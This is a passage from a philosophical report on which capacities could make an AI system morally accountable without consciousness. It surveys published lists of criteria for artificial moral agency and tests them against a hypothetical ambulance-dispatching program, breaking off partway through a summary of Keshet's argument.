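# Criteria for artificial moral agency: which capacities make a system accountable without consciousness

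## What is meant by a moral agent, accountability and consciousness

A moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. An ordinary adult is the standard example. Philosophers have long debated whether children, people with psychopathy, and companies are moral agents, and some treat companies as agents distinct from their members. As developers give computer programs more decisions with moral stakes, the question also arises of whether a program could be a moral agent and what it would need to be one. A common answer is that it would need to be conscious, and that programs are not. Others, including Semler (2025) in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argue that the capacities that make something a moral agent do not depend on consciousness.

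Some of this disagreement is about what words mean, so this report defines its terms first. Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe surveyed the debate over artificial moral agency in 2020 and doubted that its participants were all discussing the same thing (quoted in Semler's 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*).

### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is something that acts rather than merely moves, as a falling rock does. A bear that tears open a tent and eats the campers' food is acting because it smells the food, wants it and goes after it. The campers may chase the bear off and buy a stronger box, but they are unlikely to blame it, because it didn't know that the food was theirs or that taking it was wrong. Semler similarly argues that toddlers act but are not yet moral agents because they lack moral concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of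 Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers generally think animals and very young children lack the powers that moral responsibility requires.

The bear was causally responsible for the loss, as a storm can be. Even a full moral agent can cause a disaster without being to blame for it. For example, someone might flip a switch with no reason to expect anything unusual and set off an explosion.

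A moral patient is something that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Moral agents are usually assumed to be a subset of moral patients. Semler sees no obvious reason why this has to be so, and objects to building it into the definition. If being an agent requires being a patient, and being a patient requires feelings, then a program without feelings is excluded before anyone has looked at what it can do. Excluding it may be right, but that needs an argument.

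### Obligations, blame and competence

"Moral agency" has several meanings. The philosopher Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they have duties and are open to praise and blame. Gary Watson defines them as those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters. Semler counts eight notions of moral agency in the literature. The three most important are having obligations, being open to praise and blame, and acting competently, and cases of one without another are easy to find.

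Competence in moral matters is different from accountability. A well-made program for matching donated kidneys to patients might do the job more fairly than a tired committee, but nobody would think that it deserved praise. A corrupt judge handles moral matters very badly, yet is clearly open to blame.

Obligation and blame are harder to separate, and Semler proposes two types of moral agent to do so. A "deontic" moral agent can do wrong, meaning that it makes sense to call its actions right or wrong. A "responsible" moral agent can also be blameworthy for doing wrong. Semler's thesis illustrates the difference with two cases. In one, a man is coerced into stealing his coworker's dog. Semler claims that the man did wrong but isn't responsible. The other, from the philosopher Michael McKenna, is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious cognitive impairment and kills without meaning to,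 but knows to some extent that he has done something wrong.

Taking the dog may have been permissible if the threat was bad enough, so Lennie is the better example. One could still reply that he is partly responsible, and that there is only one type of moral agency, which people have to different degrees. Semler answers that responsibility comes in degrees, but being the kind of thing whose acts can be wrong does not. Whichever view is right, showing that a program broke a moral rule would not yet show that anyone could properly blame it.

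### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Watson's 1996 article *Two Faces of Responsibility* distinguishes two things people do when they call somebody responsible. One is to say that an action reveals what the agent values or is like. Watson calls this attributability, and Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* describes it as the action's expressing where the person "stands on questions of value". The other is to hold the agent accountable, which means that others may demand that the agent meet a norm, and may blame, sanction or require repair if it does not. Because sanctions hurt, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Watson's example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a person whose "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn respect for the standards in question. That person's cruelty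 is attributable to them, but it may be unfair to blame them as harshly as anyone else.

David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued for a third sense. Answerability is the sense in which one can ask an agent for its reasons and the agent can give them. His examples show what each sense is for:

- **Attributability.** The mother of a serial killer judges her son to be worthless and cannot stop caring about him. Her care reveals something deep about her. Asking her to justify it would be pointless, Shoemaker thinks, because it never rested on reasons.
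- **Answerability.** Every year Martha hints at what she would like for her wedding anniversary, and every year her husband George buys carnations, the flowers she likes least. She is disappointed in him. She could fairly ask what he was thinking.
- **Accountability.** Martha finds proof that George has been having several affairs, and swings a golf club at him. He has broken a basic demand of the marriage, and she is holding him to it.

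Angela Smith (2012) retells these cases in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that borrows Shoemaker's title, but she rejects the lesson he draws from them. She holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Against attributability as a separate kind, she points out that obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of how a person treats others, yet we don't hold the person responsible for it. We might call Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, but we take it back when we learn that he has a severe form of the disorder. Against accountability as a separate kind, she changes the carnation story so that Martha loses patience and tells George, with real resentment, that she doesn't like carnations. Martha is now holding him to account, but Smith argues that George can't have become responsible in a new sense, because nothing about him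 has changed. In her view, the affairs differ from the flowers only in being a worse failing.

I​t is a good objection to those two examples, which differ in how badly George behaves and not in what he is able to do. It has less force against the later version of the theory. Shoemaker, in *Responsibility From the Margins*, a book of 2015, gives each sense its own set of required capacities, and Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of the book under the same title, sets them out:

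| Sense | What the agent must have | Typical responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | A character, made up of cares and commitments | Admiration, disdain |
| Answerability | The ability to weigh reasons for doing something against reasons for not doing it | Approval, disapproval |
| Accountability | The ability to take others' standpoints as giving one reasons, or to feel what they feel | Gratitude, anger |

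On this scheme, a person can qualify in one sense but not another. Shoemaker holds that disdain is a fitting response to psychopaths' cruelty, but that they are not accountable, because the point of anger is to make someone take in what he has done, and they cannot. Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities, he thinks, are accountable because they can feel what they have done to somebody, but not answerable because they judge reasons poorly. This second case implies that accountability isn't just answerability with extra requirements.

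Talbert doubts that anger must aim to get through to its target. People are angry with the dead, and with committed torturers they never expect to persuade. If he is right, being unable to understand blame does not exempt something from all blame.

If Smith is right, an artificial system is accountable whenever its conduct reflects its own judgments about reasons and violates an obligation to someone. On Shoemaker's view, the ability to weigh reasons is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. The system would instead need a capacity for regarding other people, and he mentions feeling when he describes that capacity.

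### Two kinds of consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it is like" to be in it. The pain of burning a hand on a stove is phenomenally conscious, and so is the experience of seeing a square, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Some writers use "sentience" for the narrower capacity to have states that feel good or bad. In this report, "consciousness" without an adjective means phenomenal consciousness.

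Ned Block uses the term "access consciousness" for information being available to a system's reasoning, memory and control of action, whether or not the system feels anything. In people, access consciousness and feeling mostly occur together. For example, a person who touches a hot stove feels the pain and can also report it, remember it and avoid the stove next time.

To separate access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, philosophers imagine a being that functions exactly like a human but has no phenomenal consciousness, called a philosophical zombie. They usually discuss David Chalmers's version. The zombie touches a hot stove, screams, pulls its hand back and later warns the children, but feels nothing. Nobody claims that such beings exist. They are useful because they differ from humans only in lacking phenomenal consciousness, which is the point in dispute. Semler takes it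 as obvious that a moral agent needs access consciousness and disputes only whether it needs phenomenal consciousness, so on Semler's view a zombie could be a moral agent.

Unlike a philosophical zombie, a real program differs from a human in many ways besides any lack of phenomenal consciousness, including what it remembers, what it can foresee, and what (if anything) it wants. If blaming a chatbot seems silly, that reaction might be due to its presumed lack of consciousness or to any of these other differences.

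### Necessary and sufficient conditions, and the removal test

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary house fire but not sufficient. A philosopher who lists capacities for moral agency may be claiming that each is necessary, that together they are sufficient, or both, and these three claims need different support.

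Adult humans are a poor guide to which capacities moral agency requires, because they have nearly all the candidates together. They reason, remember, feel guilt and reflect on their own thinking. Semler warns against concluding that whatever is enough for moral agency in humans is necessary for moral agency in general.

One way to guard against the mistake is a removal test, in which we remove one capacity from an agent, leave the rest, and ask whether the agent is still accountable. If not, the capacity is necessary. For example, a surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient would be just as accountable if she had no sense of smell. It is less clear that she would be accountable if she could not recognize harm to a patient as a reason against an action.

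The test can mislead because capacities depend on each other. A person without any memory can hardly plan, so if removing memory also removes accountability, the loss of planning may be the reason. And if either of two capacities is enough for accountability, removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary, although an agent with neither would not be accountable. To test for sufficiency, one instead starts with very few capacities and adds more until blame seems appropriate. All these verdicts rest on intuitions that people formed by dealing with other people, which might be unreliable for anything very different.

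The test removes a capacity, and having a capacity is different from exercising it on a particular occasion. A surgeon still has the ability to operate while she is asleep. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes being a responsible agent in general from being responsible for a particular past act. In Semler's example, drivers press the brake many times without being aware of each press. This is evidence that a conscious being can do a particular thing without conscious attention, but it leaves open whether a being that was never conscious of anything could act in the way that moral agency requires.

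Blame can depend on whether someone lacked a capacity or had it and failed to use it. A nurse who could have foreseen that a drug would harm a patient, but didn't bother to think about it, is to blame. She has an excuse if she could not have foreseen the harm.

### The dispatcher

The dispatcher is a hypothetical program that takes emergency calls, keeps records of earlier ones, and decides where to send each of a city's ambulances. By stipulation, it has no consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be the dispatcher.

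One night the dispatcher has only one ambulance free when someone calls about a sprained ankle. Its records show that a cardiac call is likely, but it sends the ambulance to the caller with the sprained ankle. The cardiac call comes, no ambulance is available, and the patient dies.

If a human had made the same decision, the way to hold her accountable would be familiar. An inquiry would ask her why she did it. She might answer that the caller with the ankle injury was real and the heart attack was only a probability, and the inquiry could accept or reject that defence. If it rejected the defence, the family could blame her, her employer could discipline her, and she would owe them at least an apology.

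The program's allocation was one cause of the death, but flipping the switch was also one cause of the explosion. The story also leaves out details that matter. If the call records sat in a file that the allocating part of the program never reads, the information was not available to the decision, and the dispatcher is in much the same position as the person at the switch. If the program used the forecast and gave it some weight, but still sent the ambulance to the ankle, it seems more like the nurse, though only if it had the capacity to do better and to see why doing better mattered.

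The people who designed and tested the dispatcher, and whoever in the city's ambulance service decided to rely on it, may well be accountable for the death. If the dispatcher were accountable too, that would not excuse them. The question is what must be true of the dispatcher for it to be accountable as well.

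## The lists of criteria proposed since 2004

Since 2004, philosophers have published several lists of what a program like the dispatcher would need to be a moral agent. The lists are hard to compare because philosophers wrote them for different purposes. Some wanted to identify the sources of good and harm in a computer network, others wanted to know whether a program was fit to drive a bus, and only a few were asking when a program would be accountable.

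### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a test for moral agency that would not depend on whether programs have minds. They ask how little we could observe about a human being and still recognise her as an agent. If we record only that she affects her surroundings, we cannot distinguish her from an earthquake. They therefore add three conditions, defined for a system that is in some state at any moment and has a rule that determines its next state.

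- **Interactivity** means that the system and its environment can act on each other. A call comes in, the dispatcher's state changes, and an ambulance leaves the station.
- **Autonomy** means that the system can change its state without a stimulus from outside. The dispatcher might update its forecast at 3 a.m., when nobody has called.
- **Adaptability** means that the system's interactions can change the rule itself. After a winter of icy roads, the dispatcher might respond differently to the very same calls.

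Let *s* be the dispatcher's state, *i* an input, and *R* the rule that gives the next state. The dispatcher is interactive if *i* can change *s*, autonomous if *s* can change without an input, and adaptable if experience can change *R*. This autonomy is much weaker than the kind philosophers usually mean, since a kitchen timer has it while counting down.

Whether a system meets the conditions depends on how we describe it. Floridi and Sanders use the term "level of abstraction" for the set of things one chooses to observe. A patient's family might observe when they called and when the ambulance came, while an engineer observes the contents of the program's memory. Adding observations to a level produces a more concrete one.

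Their main example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to learn noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, and each box holds coloured beads for the possible moves. To choose a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. When the game ends, the operator removes one bead for each move Menace made if it lost, doubles those beads if it drew, and quadruples them if it won. Menace stops losing after enough games.

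Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and move unpredictably, but does not see it learn. Over a whole tournament, the observer does see it learn, so at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes sees that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead at random, and that only the number of beads varies. At that level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

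Suppose the ambulance service hires an engineer to read the dispatcher's code, and what looked like a changing rule turns out to be a fixed rule working on changing numbers. The dispatcher is no longer an agent at the engineer's level, although nothing about it has changed. This is awkward if we want to decide whether the dispatcher is accountable. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, treats the designer's view as the one that matters. It concludes that a program running on a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility.

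Floridi and Sanders hold that we can compare levels of abstraction and choose the one that best suits our purpose. But when the purpose is to decide whom to blame for a death, it would be strange to prefer a level at which we know less.

### Morality as a threshold

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent needs only the ability to cause moral good or evil to count as a moral agent. They imagine us watching a hospital through a security camera. Two agents, H and W, each respond to a patient, make decisions, and revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but the recording does not show which. Floridi and Sanders argue that if we can't tell which is which, we should count both as moral agents.

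They then define good and evil with a threshold function, which takes the values of everything observed at the chosen level and returns another value. The agent is morally good if this value never exceeds a tolerance that people agreed on beforehand, and evil if it does. For an email filter, the value could be the percentage of messages it files wrongly.

The dispatcher's decision can serve as a worked example, with invented numbers. Suppose an ambulance should reach any life-threatening case within 8 minutes, and the cardiac patient waited 26. It was the tenth late response among 200 life-threatening calls that month. Suppose also that the dispatcher had put the chance of a cardiac call at 30%, and that the city scores the harm of missing such a call at 100 and the harm of making the ankle patient wait at 1. The city could choose any of these threshold functions:

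| What the function measures | Value | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of life-threatening calls answered late this month | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% | 5% | Good |
| Longest delay beyond the target | 26 − 8 = 18 minutes | 10 minutes | Evil |
| Expected harm of sending the ambulance, minus expected harm of holding it back | (0.3 × 100) − 1 = 29 | 5 | Evil |

The monthly share and the longest delay would have been the same if the dispatcher had had no forecast. The expected-harm function requires a more concrete level, at which we can observe the forecast. It comes closest to what an inquiry would ask. If the forecast had been 2%, the function's value would have been 2 − 1 = 1, and the dispatcher would have passed even though the patient died.

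Floridi and Sanders accept that people must use their own ethical judgment to set the tolerance. Calling the dispatcher "evil" then means that it failed to meet a standard somebody else chose, whether or not it understood that standard or could have taken it as a reason.

### Being a source of harm and being to blame for it

An obvious objection is that this sets the bar far too low. The bear from the campsite interacts with its surroundings, moves without prompting, learns where the food is, and does harm. Menace, a noughts and crosses program simple enough to run on matchboxes, could pass as well. Floridi and Sanders suggest that if a company sold a computer game with an opponent like Menace, the game might sell badly because the program lost too often. The program would then behave "unethically" if it still lost after enough training, so it would count as an evil agent for playing badly.

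Floridi and Sanders agree that praising or blaming such a program would be ridiculous. They reply that identifying the source of good or evil is separate from deciding whether the source is responsible. Parents tell a small child that it has done something bad long before the child is responsible for what it does. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although the dog treats the search as a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother after trying hard not to, so he was the source of the evil without being responsible for it.

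They call anything "accountable" if it is the source of a morally significant action in this way. This sense of the word is weaker than Watson's, so calling a program accountable does not imply that anybody may blame it. They propose repairing, isolating or deleting a harmful program instead.

The reply is consistent, but it means that they are answering a different question. Meeting their list of criteria takes a little more than causal responsibility, since storms do not learn, but the list leaves out everything that separates the bear from the campers. One could also track the sources of harm without using the word "agent". Brey (2014) proposes "moral factor" for any component of a network that has moral implications, as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts.

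Floridi and Sanders think that something is lost if only people can be accountable. Large teams write software, other programs generate parts of it, and sometimes no individual can answer for the result. Their proposal does not solve this problem, though the problem is real. A city can find and repair a faulty dispatcher without calling it a moral agent, just as a garage can with a faulty brake. Learning that the dispatcher caused the harm will not tell the family who should apologise.

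### Lists for building and using machines

Some lists are for engineers. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) explains the four kinds of ethical agent he had introduced the year before. An "ethical impact agent" is one whose actions have good or bad effects, so even a watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An "implicit ethical agent" has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks the balance before paying out.

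An "explicit ethical agent" can identify what matters ethically in a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A "full ethical agent" can make ethical judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts or desires that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal human adult.

The dispatcher is an ethical impact agent regardless of how it works internally. If its programmer had prevented it from sending the last ambulance to a minor injury, it would also be an implicit ethical agent. It would be an explicit ethical agent only if it weighed the pain of the caller with the sprained ankle against the danger to someone who has not called yet.

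Moor defines full ethical agents by the features we usually attribute to agents like ourselves, including consciousness, but he does not argue that ethics requires consciousness. He asks why a machine would need it to make ethical decisions, since a chess program plays chess without it. This may be a good argument about competence, but a competent machine need not be accountable, as with the program for matching kidneys. If a robot is not a full ethical agent, Moor suggests that we hold it causally responsible and fix it.

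Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that Moor's weaker kinds are not agents at all. This is easy to accept for the watch but harder for a machine that weighs principles and can defend the result. Moor thinks that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. He wanted engineers to aim for explicit agents, writing in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that full agents are too high an aim for now and implicit ones are too low.

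Moor's way of checking whether a robot has got there is to ask it to justify its decisions and then compare its answers with those of good human decision-makers. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text, make this test easy to run but harder to interpret. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, points out that a model may produce an explanation after the fact that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Older criteria for artificial moral agents, he argues, assumed that one could look inside a program and find the rules it followed. He proposes ten criteria that rely mainly on behaviour:

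- The model's conduct should fit widely accepted moral principles ("moral concordance") and take account of the situation ("context sensitivity").
- It should stick to a coherent set of values ("normative integrity") while respecting moral pluralism ("metaethical awareness").
- It should withstand attempts to subvert it ("system resilience"), accept correction ("corrigibility") and merit people's trust ("trustworthiness").
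- It should give some usable insight into its reasoning ("partial transparency"), work independently within ethical limits ("functional autonomy") and be able to go beyond the moral ideas in its training data ("moral imagination").

Brophy's criteria are for deciding whether a language model behaves well enough to use. He assumes that language models have no moral agency, and he sets responsibility aside because it probably belongs to designers, companies and regulators. He illustrates the criteria with an imaginary self-driving public bus and reports that ChatGPT-4o simulated the bus's ethical reasoning well, though this does not make the bus a moral agent.

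The difference matters most for transparency. Brophy accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", in which the model justifies its output with good reasons that need not have caused it. Suppose the dispatcher favoured the ankle patient because of their postcode, but told the inquiry that the heart attack had been only a probability. This defence might be reasonable, and might help the inquiry decide whether sending the ambulance was acceptable. But it would not meet the requirement of answerability, which is that an agent give its own reasons.

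### Apparent intentions, social roles and empathy

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) builds on Floridi and Sanders but sets stricter conditions, because he does not want bacteria and computer viruses to count as responsible moral agents. His first condition is autonomy, which means that nobody directly controls the robot, so a remote-controlled drone fails. The second is intentionality. The robot's behaviour must be so complex that we have to explain it by attributing to the robot a disposition or intention to do good or harm. The third is responsibility, which requires that we can make sense of the behaviour only by assuming that the robot has a duty to someone.

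A robot nurse could meet all three conditions, though Sullins did not think anyone had built one that did. It would be enough for the robot to act as though it believed it had a duty to care for its patients, and for this apparent belief to guide how it dealt with moral problems, even if it had no real intentions or beliefs. Sullins accepted appearances because we cannot prove that other humans have intentions in the strongest sense either.

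But even if we cannot prove that people have intentions, it may still matter whether they have them. If we found out that the robot nurse had been replaying a recording of a human nurse's shift, we would stop saying that it had meant to comfort anyone, even if its behaviour had looked deliberate. Sullins could reply that a recording would soon fail with a new patient, and that nothing could appear to have intentions for long without the capacity for them. That is plausible, but it would make the capacity the criterion and the appearance only evidence for it.

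Sullins's third condition is also ambiguous, because "responsibility" can mean having a duty or being accountable for an outcome. A lifeguard has a responsibility to the swimmers because of her role, even before anything has gone wrong. Whether she is accountable when a swimmer drowns depends on what she could have seen and done. Sullins's condition concerns the first kind of responsibility. He concludes that a robot that meets all three conditions has moral responsibilities and rights, but he does not explain why a robot that acts as if it had a duty can fairly be blamed for neglecting it.

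DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, starts from the idea that a moral agent pursues the good on purpose. She lists four requirements:

- **Embodiment.** The agent must have effects in the physical world, although the part that decides can be far away from the part that acts.
- **Learning.** The agent must change how it decides in response to earlier results. In a more advanced form, it would also revise the moral rules it began with.
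- **Empathy.** The agent must recognise that others have thoughts and needs of their own. A robot that rushes to help should be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack.
- **A teleology toward the good.** Someone must have designed the agent to be good, and the agent must want to be good.

The dispatcher is embodied in this sense because it moves ambulances. But a condition that a program can meet by sending instructions to a driver rules out little. What it does rule out seems arbitrary, since someone who ruins a friend's reputation entirely online has still wronged the friend.

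Empathy is a more interesting addition. DeBaets describes it as a capacity to detect needs and give them weight, and she suggests that a robot could do this by measuring body language and tone of voice. This resembles one half of Shoemaker's condition for accountability, which is taking other people's standpoints as reasons, but it doesn't obviously resemble the other half, which is feeling what they feel. Moor similarly suggests that a robot could use a theory of human needs in place of emotions. If Shoemaker is right that either half is enough, a system without feelings might still qualify, but it would have to treat the needs it detected as reasons, not just as measurements.

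The desire to be good is the hardest of the four conditions to check. DeBaets thinks consciousness is not necessary because a machine that consistently decides to behave morally, and learns to do it better, is a moral agent "in a very real sense". She does not say how to tell a machine that wants to be good from one that merely does good things, though her definition of "moral" depends on that distinction.

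### Knowing right from wrong

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, ties moral agency to accountability by definition. In a journal article of 2009 he described the standard account, on which two capacities are necessary for moral agency and together sufficient. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which requires at least that one be the direct cause of one's behaviour. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities:

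1. understanding moral concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "obligatory"
2. grasping basic moral principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it
3. identifying the facts that make a rule relevant
4. applying the rule correctly in clear cases

Consciousness is not on the list, although Himma argues that every item presupposes it.

This list explains why the bear is not to blame, and it gives the inquiry criteria to check. The dispatcher may be able to recognize that the forecast is relevant to a rule that the sickest people come first. It is less clear that the dispatcher understands "obligatory" as anything more than a label for the options its programmers ranked highest.

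One might worry that a system could know all the moral rules and still have no morality of its own, because engineers gave it the rules. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) sets a threshold of three capacities for what it calls "AI's own ethics", an ethical standpoint that belongs to the system and not just to its designers. The system must be able to work out which moral principles it should follow, intend to do what is right according to those principles, and revise them when it finds that they are inconsistent.

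Lu supports this by comparing two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions and rated them with methods people had designed. AlphaGo, a later program for the board game Go, learned strategies that human players went on to study and adopt. We speak of AlphaGo as having insight into Go because this best explains its play. Lu thinks we would have a similar reason to say a program had its own ethics if it developed new principles, applied them to new cases, and influenced human moral thinking.

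Lu argues that current language models do not meet the threshold because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next piece of text and cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. The appeal to prediction fits badly with Lu's claim that a system's capacities matter and the process behind them does not. AlphaGo counts, for example, even though it only calculates its chances of winning. By the same standard, the way to find out whether a language model can derive moral principles is to test it, whatever it does internally.

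The threshold is also not a test of accountability. Lu leaves open whether full moral agency and responsibility require consciousness. Accountability may not require having one's own ethics, since someone who took all her principles from her parents and never questioned them can still be to blame for breaking them.

### Which capacities the lists include

In the table below, "yes" means that a list includes the capacity, "partly" means that it includes something weaker or something that implies the capacity, and a dash means that it does not mention the capacity.

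| List | What it defines | Deciding | Acting | Memory | Foresight | Self-correction | Moral understanding | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | A source of good or evil | Partly | Yes | Partly | — | Partly | — | Not required |
| Moor, explicit agents | Ethical competence | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | Not required |
| Moor, full agents | An agent like a human adult | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | Required |
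| Sullins | A moral agent with duties | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | Partly | Not required |
| Himma | Accountability | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | Presupposed |
| DeBaets | An agent that pursues the good | Yes | Yes | Partly | — | Partly | Partly | Not required |
| Brophy | Fitness for use | Yes | Partly | — | — | Partly | Partly | Not required |
| Lu | Having an ethics of one's own | Yes | Yes | — | — | Yes | Yes | Not required |

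Every list includes deciding and acting in some form, and every list except Floridi and Sanders's includes at least a simulation of moral understanding. Memory appears only where an author requires learning, which implies retaining something from earlier experience. None of the lists names foresight, even though an inquiry into the ambulance decision would spend much of its time on whether the dispatcher could have foreseen the cardiac call. The authors may have taken foresight for granted, since nobody can apply a rule against harming people without some idea of what will harm them. Its absence therefore doesn't show that an agent could be accountable without it.

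Most of the lists do not require consciousness, but they support accountability without it less than this suggests. Only Sullins and DeBaets claim that a machine without consciousness could be a responsible moral agent, and both rely heavily on how the machine behaves. Floridi and Sanders agree that it makes no sense to blame a program, Moor would repair one instead, Brophy assumes language models are not moral agents, and Lu leaves the question of responsibility open.

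## Deciding and acting

Every list of criteria in the previous section requires a moral agent to decide and act in some form. People use the word "decided" loosely. They say that the dispatcher decided to send the last ambulance to someone with a sprained ankle, and also that a vending machine decided to keep their money. We therefore need an account of deciding and acting to tell whether the dispatcher did both in a sense that matters for accountability.

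### Intentional action

Someone's arm can go up without her raising it, for example because somebody tickled her in her sleep. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the most widely accepted answer is the causal theory of action, which holds that an intentional action is an event caused by certain of the agent's mental states.

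Donald Davidson, who pioneered the modern theory, explained actions by pairs of a belief and a desire. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Larry may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, which would make just as much sense of the trip. For Davidson, the haircut is Larry's real reason because the belief and desire about the haircut caused him to go. Later versions usually add an intention, since a desire doesn't settle what to do. Somebody can want clean teeth and know that a dentist could clean them, yet go for years without seeing one.

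An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In another of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. This is a single action, but he didn't intend to alert the burglar. Similarly, the dispatcher might intentionally send an ambulance to the ankle patient without intentionally depriving the cardiac patient of one. That would not be enough to excuse the dispatcher, just as it doesn't excuse the careless nurse, who didn't intend to harm her patient.

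The mental states must also cause the behaviour in the right way. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He realises he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His belief and desire gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and it can happen in programs too. Suppose the dispatcher calculates that it could clear its queue by releasing the last ambulance, the calculation uses up the computer's memory, and the resulting crash releases the ambulance.

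One repair to the theory requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require guidance, meaning that the agent must keep adjusting its behaviour to what it learns. If the rope had been sticky, the frightened climber's hands would not have compensated. The crash would likewise have released the ambulance even if the dispatcher had just learned of a heart attack. Guidance is more useful for judging programs, because engineers can test it by changing the situation while the program runs.

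Some philosophers reject the causal theory and explain an action by its goal. To find out why Mary ate her asparagus, they ask whether she would still have eaten it if it had been unhealthy, or if it had tasted bad. We can ask the same kind of question about a program without first finding beliefs and desires inside it.

### What makes a selection a decision

To decide is to settle on one option in the light of reasons. On the night of the two calls, the dispatcher could either send the ambulance or hold it back, and several quite different procedures could have led it to send:

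- **Random selection.** The program draws a number and sends the ambulance if the number is even. Nothing about either patient affects the result.
- **Rule execution.** The program always sends the nearest free ambulance to whoever has waited longest. The length of the wait affects the result, but the forecast cannot.
- **Optimisation.** The program calculates a score for each option and takes the highest.
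- **Decision.** The program represents both options, weighs what counts for and against each, and settles on one.

When people decide to toss a coin or follow a rule, their decision is the choice of method. Optimisation is harder to separate from deciding. If the scores reflect the pain of the ankle patient and the danger to the next caller, comparing them may be how the program weighs reasons. But optimisation does not always involve weighing anything, since water runs downhill to the lowest point of a valley without comparing routes.

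A decision also has to last. After assigning the ambulance, the dispatcher should treat it as unavailable, plan its trip to the hospital, and reconsider the assignment only if something new comes up. A program that recalculates from scratch every second, and would recall the ambulance whenever the scores changed slightly, has a top-ranked option but has not made a decision. In the causal theory, intentions play this role.

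### Levels of agency

Some things act but cannot decide in this sense. Semler notes that some philosophers say agency requires only behaviour directed at a goal or norm, so bacteria and simple programs that learn from reward count as agents. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) distinguish three more demanding kinds of agency. They mainly ask whether such agency makes something a moral patient, but the same distinctions help with moral agency. The dispatcher examples in the table are invented.

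| Kind of agency | What it requires | What the dispatcher might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and responding | Reacting to the environment, as a thermostat does | Send an ambulance when a call arrives |
| Learning and pursuing goals | Learning which outputs serve a goal | Move ambulances closer to icy roads after several slow responses |
| Intentional | Beliefs, desires and intentions that together turn perception into behaviour | Believe that a cardiac call is likely, want to reach the patient in time, and intend to hold an ambulance back |
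| Reflective | Accepting or rejecting one's own beliefs, desires and intentions | Notice that it favours people already on the line, and reject that preference |
| Rational | Judging whether one's attitudes and actions are justified, and adopting principles | Conclude that the preference is unfair and adopt a rule against it |

How a program learned can affect whether it counts as an agent. In supervised learning, a program learns to reproduce correct answers that people supply. In reinforcement learning, it tries outputs and receives rewards according to how well they work. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only it is sensitive to what an output is good for. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*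 that current AI has even the basic agency of a bacterium, largely because designers set its objectives. The next section discusses this objection.

Accountability seems to require at least intentional agency, since holding someone accountable involves asking for their reasons for acting. A toddler who hides his sister's shoe may have intentional agency, but he is not accountable. Whether reflective or rational agency is also necessary depends on how much reflection or rationality we require. Many adults who could examine their motives rarely do, and they are still to blame for their actions.

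### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that today's language models cannot be responsible because they do not have the right kind of agency. His argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", in which an agent's actions express commitments that the agent can justify or disown.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
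3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack free will in this sense.
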